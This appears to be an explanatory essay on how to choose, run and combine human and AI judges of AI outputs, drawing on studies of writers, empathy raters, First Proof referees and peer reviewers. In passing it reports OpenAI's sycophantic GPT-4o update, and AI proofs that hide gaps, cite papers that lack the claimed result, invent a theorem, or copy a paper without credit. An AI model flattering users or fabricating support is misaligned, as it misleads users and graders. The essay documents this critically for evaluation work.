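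The results give reason for caution about relying on credentials. Analysts used the method in 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, and Colson and Cooke report that under a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The others may still have known their subjects, because the calibration questions test a different skill, which is knowing how far off one's estimates are likely to be. A judge of AI outputs needs this skill as well as subject knowledge, because a judge who is always certain gives no hint of which verdicts to check again.

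A developer could borrow the idea by mixing new chatbot replies with old ones that have since proved faulty or sound. She could ask each dietitian how likely it is that a reply contains a serious error, and grade the estimates with the Brier score. The old replies would have to resemble the new ones, which is also why Colson and Cooke reject general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice. She would also need many old replies, because with only ten questions a good judge can look bad about one time in fourteen.

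The method only works where there is something to measure. Colson and Cooke give the behavior of a god as an example of an unsuitable question. Most judgments of AI outputs are less extreme than that, but nobody can look up the true quality of a short story, so judges for that kind of work have to be chosen on some other basis.

### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers to judge the same passages. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts degree in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models from 2024 did the same from written instructions and examples. The judges compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without being told the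 source of either. For each pair, they said which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

In a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models, ChatGPT, by training a separate version further on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which readers chose the AI passage. The figures for the fine-tuned model are the published estimates, and those for the models given only instructions are calculated from the published odds ratios.

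| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, AI with instructions | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, AI with instructions | 29% | 51% |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

When the AI was given only instructions, it clearly lost on quality with trained writers as judges but won with general readers. After fine-tuning, it won with both groups. The choice of judge changed the winner only before fine-tuning, so a developer can't assume that a group of judges who weren't needed for one model won't be needed for the next.

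The trained writers seem to have noticed something in the first round that the general readers missed or didn't mind. A commercial AI detector identified 97% of the first-round AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more likely the detector rated a first-round passage to be from AI, the less the trained writers liked it, while the general readers' opinions hardly changed. Clichés and similar habits of style accounted for about 16% of this effect. The rest could come from subtler faults that the measurements didn't capture, or from the writers guessing which passages came from AI and marking them down for it.

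The trained writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On the quality of the first-round passages, kappa was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers, so one general reader's choice was almost no help in predicting another's. Their choices can still be informative when averaged. If every reader independently picks the AI passage 57% of the time, two of them will agree on about 51% of pairs (0.57² + 0.43²) and kappa will be around zero, but the average over hundreds of readers will still show the preference. A publisher who wants to know what will sell should care about that average. It is a poor guide to whether a particular passage is good, and the trained writers are better judges of that if one accepts their standards. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a good writer is likely to be a good reader. This is plausible, but it relies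 on the writers' credentials, and the experiment didn't test it.

### Who can tell whether a reply is empathic

Arguably, there is no fact for judges of short stories to get right. That is harder to argue for comforting messages, because the recipient either feels understood or doesn't.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another replied. Three communication specialists, a crowd of paid online workers and three AI models rated the replies on 21 components of empathy, such as whether they validated the other person's emotions or gave unwanted advice. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for rating scales that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

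The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of specialists and 0.33 between the crowd and the specialists' median rating. (Kumar and colleagues give the second figure as 0.20 in their discussion, but their results and their full list of values both give 0.33.) The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the specialists on 18 of the 21 components. In one conversation, the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different. The specialists thought this dismissed the person's feelings. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated those feelings, a third that it encouraged the person to say more, and a fourth that it showed understanding.

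An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better than the crowd, with a median of 0.60 when measured against the specialists. Its instructions included three sample conversations with the specialists' scores, which gave it some help. It was also compared with the median of three specialists, which is steadier than any one of them, so the result doesn't show that it was as good as a specialist.

Kumar and colleagues found a reason not to rule out the crowd as judges of empathy in favor of specialists or AI. For one set of conversations, they also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. The untrained crowd workers came closer to those ratings than the specialists did on six of nine components, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Most of the questions in that set asked how the reply would make the person feel, for example how understood or how accepted, and the person's own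 answer is the nearest thing to a direct check on such a question.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have inflated the ratings from both the crowd and the people seeking support, making the two look more alike than they were. That could well explain part of the similarity, but it is safer to treat "empathic" as covering two different claims. A specialist can say whether a reply follows the practices that research recommends, but she can only predict whether it comforted the person who received it, and the specialists' predictions were weak (0.11). All the replies in the study were written by humans, so it's unclear how the three kinds of judge would compare on replies from a chatbot.

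### An AI judge against individual crowd workers

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots help people stay in charge of their own decisions. In one test, a statistics student asks for guidance on a problem but doesn't want to be told the answer. Each reply starts with ten points, and an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, deducts points for faults on a list. A reply that explained everything lost seven points for giving the solution, five for leaving the student nothing to do, four for asking no guiding questions and two for giving no direction for further learning, a total of 18, so it scored zero. A reply that asked questions and suggested an experiment kept all ten.

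To compare this judge with people, the researchers had 468 online workers assess 900 replies, with about five workers per reply. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. Alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the workers' average score, but only 0.320 between a single worker and the average of the others.

So a developer who can afford just one crowd worker per reply would probably get closer to the crowd's opinion by using o3. But that opinion may be wrong, and Sturgeon and colleagues say crowd workers are not a source of ground truth here. When they reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3, which is to be expected because they wrote the list of faults it was applying. They recommend bringing in people with relevant expertise, such as professional teachers for the questions about learning.

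An AI judge that follows a written list can be more consistent than a tired crowd worker. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and for a test like this one, that decision requires most of the judgment.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Companies that run chatbots can also have their users judge outputs, at almost no cost. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

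*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with OpenAI's update. The update did well on the company's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

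The update also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal. OpenAI thought that this had probably weakened another signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because users' judgments influenced both the training and the test, the test was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with the training.

Users could reliably say whether they enjoyed the replies, but their answers were mistakenly treated as evidence that the replies were good for them. A person who has just been told that his business plan is brilliant is badly placed to judge whether that reply was good for him. User feedback after the release also helped OpenAI to see the problem. The testers felt that something was off, which is hard to weigh against a favourable statistic, and they might have won the argument if someone had asked them exactly what bothered them. OpenAI has since said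 that it will block a release over concerns of this kind even when the trials with users look good.

### Questions of value

So far, the better judge has been the one more likely to be right about something, even if only about what readers enjoy. But some disagreements about AI outputs would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. HumanAgencyBench deducts points when a chatbot agrees to be a user's romantic partner. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would see nothing wrong with this, especially in a product designed for companionship. A psychologist can estimate how many users will become dependent on such a chatbot, but her training gives her no special authority to decide how much dependence is acceptable in exchange for how much comfort. The people affected by that decision have a claim to be heard, even if they know less than she does.

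If a decision affects only one person, that person's values should settle it, and there's no need for a vote. In another HumanAgencyBench test, a simulated user has a very unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between that and more money. A chatbot loses points for steering him towards the money, even though most people would take it.

People affected by AI outputs can also have knowledge that helps in judging them. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of health chatbots in India that was developed with people who use them. Five health civil-society organisations said what the test should cover. Fifteen paid workers, all regular chatbot users and native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, then wrote the questions and judged the replies. They could tell when a reply used stilted language or recommended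 something that a family like theirs could never do. A foreign doctor would probably have missed both. AI judges also rated the replies. Their scores were very stable but bunched together, while the human judges were more sensitive to language and small factual differences.

The workers also rated accuracy, which is a problem because living in Karnataka doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a dose is correct. The developer still needs a doctor or a pharmacist for that. Fifteen people, all but one university-educated, also can't speak for the low-income and rural communities the project hopes to serve. The civil-society organisations are there partly to make up for this, but someone then has to ask whether they speak for those communities.

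Two earlier projects asked many more people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rate the replies. They recorded who each person was so that others could see how the results depend on who is asked. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting list. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own list and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

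The best reason to let the majority decide such questions is that everyone affected counts equally, and any other rule lets a smaller number of people overrule a larger one. A vote and a decision by a company's staff both impose values on millions of people, but the vote does so openly and counts more people's views.

But majorities can be careless about harm to other people. Suppose that 60% of users would like a chatbot to make jokes about a certain religion, and the 40% who object are mostly its members. The 60% lose very little if the jokes stop, but a vote gives a mild preference the same weight as a serious injury. The result also depends on who gets to vote. A thousand Americans were choosing rules for a model that people use in many other countries. Voters may also be wrong about relevant facts, such as how often people become dependent on AI companions.

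Collective Constitutional AI addressed part of this problem by looking for agreement across groups. It used Polis, an online platform that groups participants by how they vote and can score a statement by multiplying the share of each group that agrees with it. For example, if 90% of a group of 800 people and 20% of a group of 200 support a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.49.

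This protects minorities better than a simple majority does. But it also lets a fairly small group keep a rule off the list, and the software determines what counts as a group. The statements that survive tend to be ones that few people would dispute, so the list may contain nothing on the most divisive questions. The chatbot still has to give some reply when a user raises one of those questions, which leaves the developer to decide how it responds.

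A majority vote seems reasonable when the stakes are low and similar for everyone, such as in deciding how formal a chatbot should sound. When one group would bear most of the harm, its objections should carry more weight than its share of the vote. Often the developer can let each user choose, so no common rule is needed.

### Who picks and pays the judges

On any question, a judge may have a reason to prefer one answer. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap might not be due to bias, since a company may only pay for an analysis of a drug that already looks promising. But someone reading a single favourable company-funded report can't tell which explanation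 applies, and should give the report less weight either way.

Specialists can be biased without lying. Goldman's example is an expert witness who regularly testifies for the defence and knows that her next job depends on how she does in this one. A dietitian who reviews a company's chatbot every few months is in a similar position. Goldman also points out that a whole field can share a bias, for instance if its members exaggerate their findings to attract funding, and then asking more specialists from the same field doesn't help.

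Specialists who judge AI may be biased in the opposite direction, because they are judging a competitor. The trained writers in Chakrabarty's experiment came from the same group that had written the human passages. They never judged their own work and didn't know which passages came from AI, but they had an interest in human writers winning, so their first-round verdict should be treated with some caution. Their preference for the fine-tuned model is more convincing, because it went against that interest.

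A company that makes an AI judge can have an interest in the results. HumanAgencyBench used OpenAI's o3 to score 25 models, some of which OpenAI had also made. This seems to have made little difference to the results. Anthropic's models did best overall, and the rankings hardly changed when Sturgeon and colleagues repeated most of the evaluations with judges from Anthropic and Google and another from OpenAI (the correlation with o3's ranking was at least 0.91 for every type of behaviour). Evaluators have little excuse for not repeating part of an evaluation with another company's model, since doing so is cheap.

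How judges are paid can matter as much as who pays them. The workers in the Indian project earned 20 rupees for each reply they evaluated. Paying per reply rewards speed, and you can't tell from the scores which evaluations were rushed.

Picking the judges gives a developer even more influence than paying them. A company that tried both clinicians in Afrasyab's study and kept the more lenient one could report the higher pass rate even if both had judged honestly. Paying the judges a fixed fee wouldn't prevent this. It would help if the company had to name its judges before they saw any outputs and publish every verdict, including those of judges it later dropped. Having someone else choose the judges would be better still.

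### Matching the judge to the claim

The examples in the table come from this section and the previous one. Where the table lists two judges, each should answer only the part of the question that suits them.

| Claim about the output | Suitable judge | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The menus contain 30 grams of carbohydrate a day | None, since a program can add it up | Check the ingredient data |
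| The reply leaves out a danger for someone with diabetes | A dietitian | Test her on old replies with known faults |
| The passage is written in Han Kang's style | Trained writers | Hide which passages come from AI |
| General readers will enjoy the passage | Many readers of that kind | Don't treat enjoyment as quality |
| The reply made this person feel understood | The person who received it | Allow for politeness |
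| The reply meets each point on a written list | An AI judge | Have specialists check a sample, and repeat it with another company's model |
| A chatbot may act as someone's romantic partner | The people affected, after psychologists have estimated the harm | Give extra weight to those who bear the cost |

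## Running an expert panel

Once the developer of the diabetes chatbot has found good dietitians, she must decide what each of them sees, whether they may talk to each other before giving a verdict, and what a passing grade means. Mathematicians faced the same decisions when they set up First Proof, which tests AI systems on problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. They have made almost everything public, including the referees' reports, so outsiders can see how those decisions affected the results.

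### A first round without grades

For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten research questions online in February and kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone interested tried them on an AI system. The answers were proofs, and a correct proof can differ from the question author's own, so a human expert would have to assess each attempt. But the organisers appointed no one to do this and set no grading scheme.

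OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems and warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Mathematicians discussed the various attempts on a message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. In some cases, it was also hard to tell how much the people running the systems had helped.

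Another weakness of a message board is that nobody has to read a tedious proof to the end, so a lack of objections may mean either that the proof is right or that everyone stopped reading.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

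Mathematicians from different fields first submitted problems they had solved with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, and another expert checked each proof. The contributors also stated in advance, in writing, what was new in their argument and how hard the problem had been. The two contributors of Problem 6 reported several months of serious effort, while those of Problem 7 reported a few hours. These statements make it harder to decide, after an AI has solved a problem, that it was easy all along.

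The organisers then tried the candidate problems on several AI models with a 30-minute limit. They dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published work, and the models solved none of the ten that remained. This screening makes the test harder than a random sample of research problems, so the scores don't show what share of ordinary research problems AI can solve.

Four systems then had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were "harnesses", programs that call existing models many times and have them check each other's work. One came from UCLA, one from Princeton, and one, ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University jointly. ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions to grade.

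The contributors suggested referees, and the organisers recruited three for each problem. Two or three of them reviewed each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to judge the solutions themselves. An editorial board read their reports, gave each solution a single verdict, and published the reports along with its reasons.

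### What the referees didn't know

The solutions carried random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system was behind each name. OpenAI had donated money to the project, and some of the companies' donations went to modest research funding for the referees. Because of the code names, a referee who wanted to please OpenAI would not have known which solutions to favour.

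The referees knew that every solution came from an AI, because the organisers mixed in no human ones. The results therefore can't show whether the referees were harsher on machines than they would have been on colleagues. The headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) suggests a contest, but the humans had a perfect score by design, since contributors had to have solved the problems they submitted.

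The referees' anonymity was also incomplete. One complained that a solution to Problem 2 cited other papers but not his, and the editors remark that readers can work out who he is. The uncited paper was by the mathematician who had contributed the problem. Few judges could be better informed, but he also had a personal interest in seeing his ideas credited. A second referee helps here. Both referees of another solution to the same problem noticed that it followed his paper line by line without citing it.

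### What a pass means

The referees had four grades. The last column is a tally of the editors' published verdicts.

| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreement is about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy can't clearly be saved | 19 |

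The first two grades counted as a pass, so the important line was between minor and major revisions. When some referees asked where exactly that line was, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knew the field repairing the error or gap. If the referee was confident enough in the repair that nobody would need to review it, the revisions were minor, and otherwise they were major.

This is a good rule because it has referees predict whether they would want to see a paper again, a decision they make all the time, instead of answering a vague question about how big a gap is. It still leaves room for judgment, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* calls the threshold "somewhat murky".

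A second instruction barred the referees from rating a comprehensible and correct solution below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The solution to Problem 2 that copied a published paper without credit therefore passed, though a journal would probably have rejected it immediately. A solution to Problem 7 also passed, though the referees agreed that it was too poorly written to publish. A pass means only that the mathematics is right or nearly right, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that "minor revisions" doesn't mean a proof is ready for publication.

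Other definitions would have given other results. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two grading policies for proofs. Under the first, meant for olympiad solutions, a gap is substantial whenever a nontrivial argument is missing, even if the intended strategy is clear. The second accepts expert-level sketches, so a gap is minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails.

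ChatGPT's solution to Problem 10 had a coherent overall strategy but didn't prove the main technical result it relied on. One referee thought the approach works, but only with many additional arguments. Under the olympiad policy, this gap would be substantial, while under the lenient one it might well be minor. First Proof's referees recommended major revisions, so the solution failed. To understand what a pass rate measures, readers therefore need to know the grading policy as well as who did the grading.

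### Six, seven and ten

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil solved six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT five each, and the Princeton harness one, after technical faults corrupted some of its runs.

Even ProofCouncil's score varies between sources. Castelvecchi and *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers' account, both give it as six. Scientific American says "six or seven" and attributes the uncertainty to the unclear threshold. ProofCouncil's missing answer to Problem 6 may be a better explanation. ProofCouncil is built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved that problem on its own, and the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. In October they wrote that ProofCouncil had gained two problems since June to reach nine, which implies a June score of seven. Six is the better figure, because ProofCouncil had no solution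 to Problem 6 for the referees to pass.

The editors describe few disagreements among the referees. One referee rated a solution to Problem 1 "essentially flawless", while the other chose "minor revisions". On Problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a "fact" that it wrongly claimed was in the literature. They thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but agreed that finding one would take substantial work. A referee of ChatGPT's solution to Problem 10 also hesitated between major revisions and rejection. None of these differences affected whether a solution passed.

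The referees' agreement is reassuring, but they were in the same building and could question each other, so it is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. They also compared the solutions. One referee began part of a report by repeating his or her comments on a similar AI solution to the same problem.

### What a panel can do that an answer key can't

Problem 3 was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. Nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved the inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, a tiny part of the possible range. ProofCouncil missed this result, but it showed that the inequality holds when *p* is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and that it can fail for every other *p* between 1/3 and 1. It also proved the inequality for a further family of values, a result that appears to be new.

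A grader who compared this answer with the contributors' proof would have had to fail it, but all three referees recommended minor revisions because what it proved was correct and partly original. On Problem 5, ProofCouncil again used a different approach from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger result in the process.

Grading against an answer key can also be too lenient. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports a test of another system on First Proof's October problems, in which a second language model compared the system's results with the published answers. This is much cheaper than a panel, but the paper acknowledges that the grades are based on final statements, not on a review of the proofs. On Problem 5 in June, ChatGPT reached the right conclusion with a faulty proof. All three referees rejected it, but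 a comparison of conclusions would have passed it.

In that proof, ChatGPT had quoted a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which hid the main difficulty of the problem. The editors note that a non-expert would have had trouble spotting the error. The error was typical. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions tended to work out the routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes by mentioning "standard arguments" or citing a paper that doesn't contain the result. On Problem 4, ChatGPT invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, credited it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, and deduced the answer from it.

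Checking a few randomly chosen pages is therefore a poor way to judge such proofs, because most pages are fine. It is better to work out first where the difficulty lies and read that part most skeptically. The contributors' advance statements can help locate it. For Problem 8, they predicted that the final verification would be the hardest part for an AI, with a 40–50% chance of success. None of the four solutions passed, and ChatGPT's offered only a vague paragraph at the crucial step.

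### Negative marks in the third batch

For the third batch, in October 2026, about 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade five systems on ten new problems, this time with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) says they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A badly written proof with no citations could now get a high mark for correctness and low marks for the other two, instead of a single grade for all three.

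Marks ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a problem that a system declined to answer. A score of at least 0.5 for correctness counted as correct. Suppose, to simplify, that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A system with a probability *p* of being right can expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

from answering, which is positive only if *p* is more than a half. A system that knows its own limits should then stay silent on problems it will probably get wrong, and the referees needn't spend hours finding the mistake.

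Only Siege, which Anthropic built on its model Claude Opus 5.5, seems to have made much use of the option to decline. It declined five problems and got three of the other five right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten right, so the answers Siege did give were no more reliable than Astra's, though five answers are too few to establish much. ProofCouncil, now running mainly on Astra, got nine. A harness called MerLean got four, and Humanize, which used Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, got none. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

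*First Proof* (2026) presents this as an improvement of two problems each for ProofCouncil and OpenAI. The systems probably improved, but both the problems and the scoring changed between the two batches. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the batches for that reason, which is also a reason for caution in subtracting one score from the other.

The separate marks also showed weaknesses that a single grade would have hidden. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average mark for exposition.

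### How far reviewers agree

First Proof's referees judged whether proofs were correct. Reviewers who judge whether work is good enough agree much less. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021 (cited in Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*).

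How serious this disagreement is depends on the acceptance rate. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the other would reject 75% of its choices on average. The actual committees did better than chance at that acceptance rate, but an author whose paper was accepted could not assume that a second committee would have accepted it. A developer therefore learns little about how good an AI reviewer is by checking whether it predicts a committee's decisions, since another human committee wouldn't predict them well either.

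Kim and colleagues instead studied reviewers' individual criticisms. They collected the published reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones on three levels and, for those with at least some significance, decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

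A second scientist rated the criticisms of 27 papers. The two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on its significance. This fits the contrast between First Proof and NeurIPS, and is a good reason to ask about correctness separately from significance.

The agreement coefficients are harder to interpret. On correctness, Cohen's kappa was only 0.28, which counts as "fair". Kim and colleagues prefer another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82, or "almost perfect". The two differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. The published values fit two scientists who each accept about 89% of the criticisms. For kappa, chance agreement is then 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.804. For AC1, it is 2 × 0.89 × 0.11 ≈ 0.196. This gives

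κ = (0.858 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.28

AC1 = (0.858 − 0.196) / (1 − 0.196) ≈ 0.82

Neither number shows whether the scientists can identify the bad criticisms, which is probably what an editor would want to know. We can estimate this roughly using the same assumption. The scientists disagreed about 14.2% of the criticisms, so each rejected about 7.1% that the other accepted. Each rejected 11% in all, which leaves about 3.9% that both rejected. So when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. "Almost perfect" is a misleading label for that level of agreement, and anyone reporting a panel's agreement should also give the figure for the rarer verdict.

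### AI reviewers on the panel

The scientists judged that, on average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were correct, highly significant and supported by enough evidence, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer they rated best. But the AI models made more false criticisms. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best human reviewer.

Two features of the study make the comparison less clear. The AI models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the AI, but it could just as easily have helped, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out typos, which don't count as highly significant. The scientists also had to say which AI reviewers matched the best human one, so they knew which reviewers were AI, at least in that part of the study.

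Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a panel's criticisms become less varied when AI models replace people. They counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and it had agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a test set. When they compared criticisms from two different reviewers, about 21% of the pairs matched if both reviewers were AI models, but only about 3% if both were human.

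Three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46.3% of cases. Replacing three human reviewers with three AI ones would therefore lose about half of the human objections. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks more promising, because about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and roughly 82% of those were correct. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may have different weaknesses, but models trained on similar material could well remain alike.

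### How many judges to use

Kim and colleagues also give a figure that helps with deciding the size of a panel. When one human reviewer made a criticism, a given second human reviewer made the same one 25.8% of the time. Suppose that every problem in a paper is equally easy to find and that reviewers find problems independently. Each reviewer then finds about 26% of them, and *n* reviewers together find a share of

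1 − 0.742ⁿ

which is 59% for three reviewers. Finding 90% would take eight.

The real numbers are probably different, because some problems are obvious and others are subtle. Several reviewers will report the same obvious problems, which makes each reviewer look more thorough than he is, and all eight may miss the subtle ones. Reviewers also leave out problems they notice but consider unimportant. Still, the calculation shows why two or three referees can agree that a paper is sound even though they have all missed something.

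First Proof could manage with two or three referees because they didn't have to list everything wrong with a proof. One fatal error was enough to reject it. Compiling a complete list of the faults in a medical chatbot's advice takes more readers, or readers with different specialities who will look for different things.

### Grading costs more than answering

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Thirty referees worked for two days, a total of 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half for each of the 39 solutions. ChatGPT's solutions cost about $12 each and ProofCouncil's about $350 each. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 4 cost $951, and the referees rejected it.

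The grading was fast by academic standards, since a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more to review. But it is too slow to keep up with what AI companies now produce. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems that OpenAI's October release claimed to solve fully or in part, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 each, and reports that 42% come with a complete formal proof. At First Proof's pace, refereeing the other 216 or so would take about 330 expert-days, or 11 days of full-time work for 30 mathematicians. Many of the papers may be harder to read than a 12-page answer, and 14 have already needed repairs.

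Scarce expert time shouldn't all go to the most exciting results, because famous problems attract expert readers without anyone having to recruit them. On 20 May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If the experts who choose to read the proof confirm it, that is excellent evidence that it is correct, and no further panel is needed.

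An announced solution is much weaker evidence about how good the AI system is. Adamczewski and Bloom explain why in *FrontierMath Erdős*, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so an announced solution is "a numerator without a denominator". Outsiders often don't know how many attempts the company made, what they cost, or how much mathematicians helped. First Proof, by contrast, fixed its ten problems in advance, ran the systems itself, and published the failures and the costs. OpenAI's October release is better than most in this respect because it reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, which puts its claimed success rate at around 9%.

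### A panel for the diabetes chatbot

The developer of the diabetes chatbot can borrow much of this, including First Proof's rule for minor revisions. A fault in a reply is minor if the dietitian judging it would let a competent colleague correct the reply and send it to the patient without showing it to her again. This test is better than a rating from one to five, because two dietitians can mean different things by a three.

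She should score safety separately from clarity. Unlike First Proof, the developer can also mix in replies written by human dietitians, in the same layout and at about the same length. If the panel also rejects a fifth of those, a similar rejection rate for the chatbot looks less alarming.

The dietitians should write down their verdicts and reasons before they talk to each other. A confident colleague can change someone's mind without a good argument, and afterwards nobody can tell which verdicts were independent. If discussion changes a verdict, the developer should keep both versions. She should also publish the reasons where she can, so that a reader who disagrees with a verdict can see whether the dietitian spotted a real danger or applied a stricter standard.

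Suppose she has 200 replies and each takes a dietitian ten minutes. Two readers per reply would take about 67 hours, and a third reader for every reply would add another 33. If the first two disagree as often as the dietitians in the study by Szymanski and colleagues, on about a quarter of cases, sending only those 50 replies to a third reader would take about 8 hours. But the third reader would then never see a dangerous reply that both dietitians approved. She can also send the third reader a random 20 of the replies they agreed on, which would take about three more hours. This won't catch every mistake, but it will give her some idea of how common such mistakes are.

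## Combining several verdicts: majority, weighting and adjudication

The developer of the diabetes chatbot now has two or three dietitians' verdicts on each reply and needs to combine them into one. Most people would take the majority verdict. Its reliability depends on how often each judge is right and on whether the judges tend to be wrong about the same replies.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed why a majority can be more reliable than its members. His jury theorem assumes that there are two possible verdicts, one of them correct, that every judge has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and that the judges' errors are independent. If *p* is more than a half, a majority of three judges is right more often than one judge, a majority of five is right more often still, and the probability that the majority is right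 approaches 1 as more judges are added.

Take five judges who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are. There are ten ways to pick three judges out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the probability is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

With 25 such judges it is about 0.98.

The theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the five judges is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives the majority about a 32% chance of being right, and adding more judges lowers it further. This can happen wherever there is a popular misconception. If most lay people think honey is harmless for diabetics because it is natural, a large enough panel of them will almost certainly approve a reply that says so.

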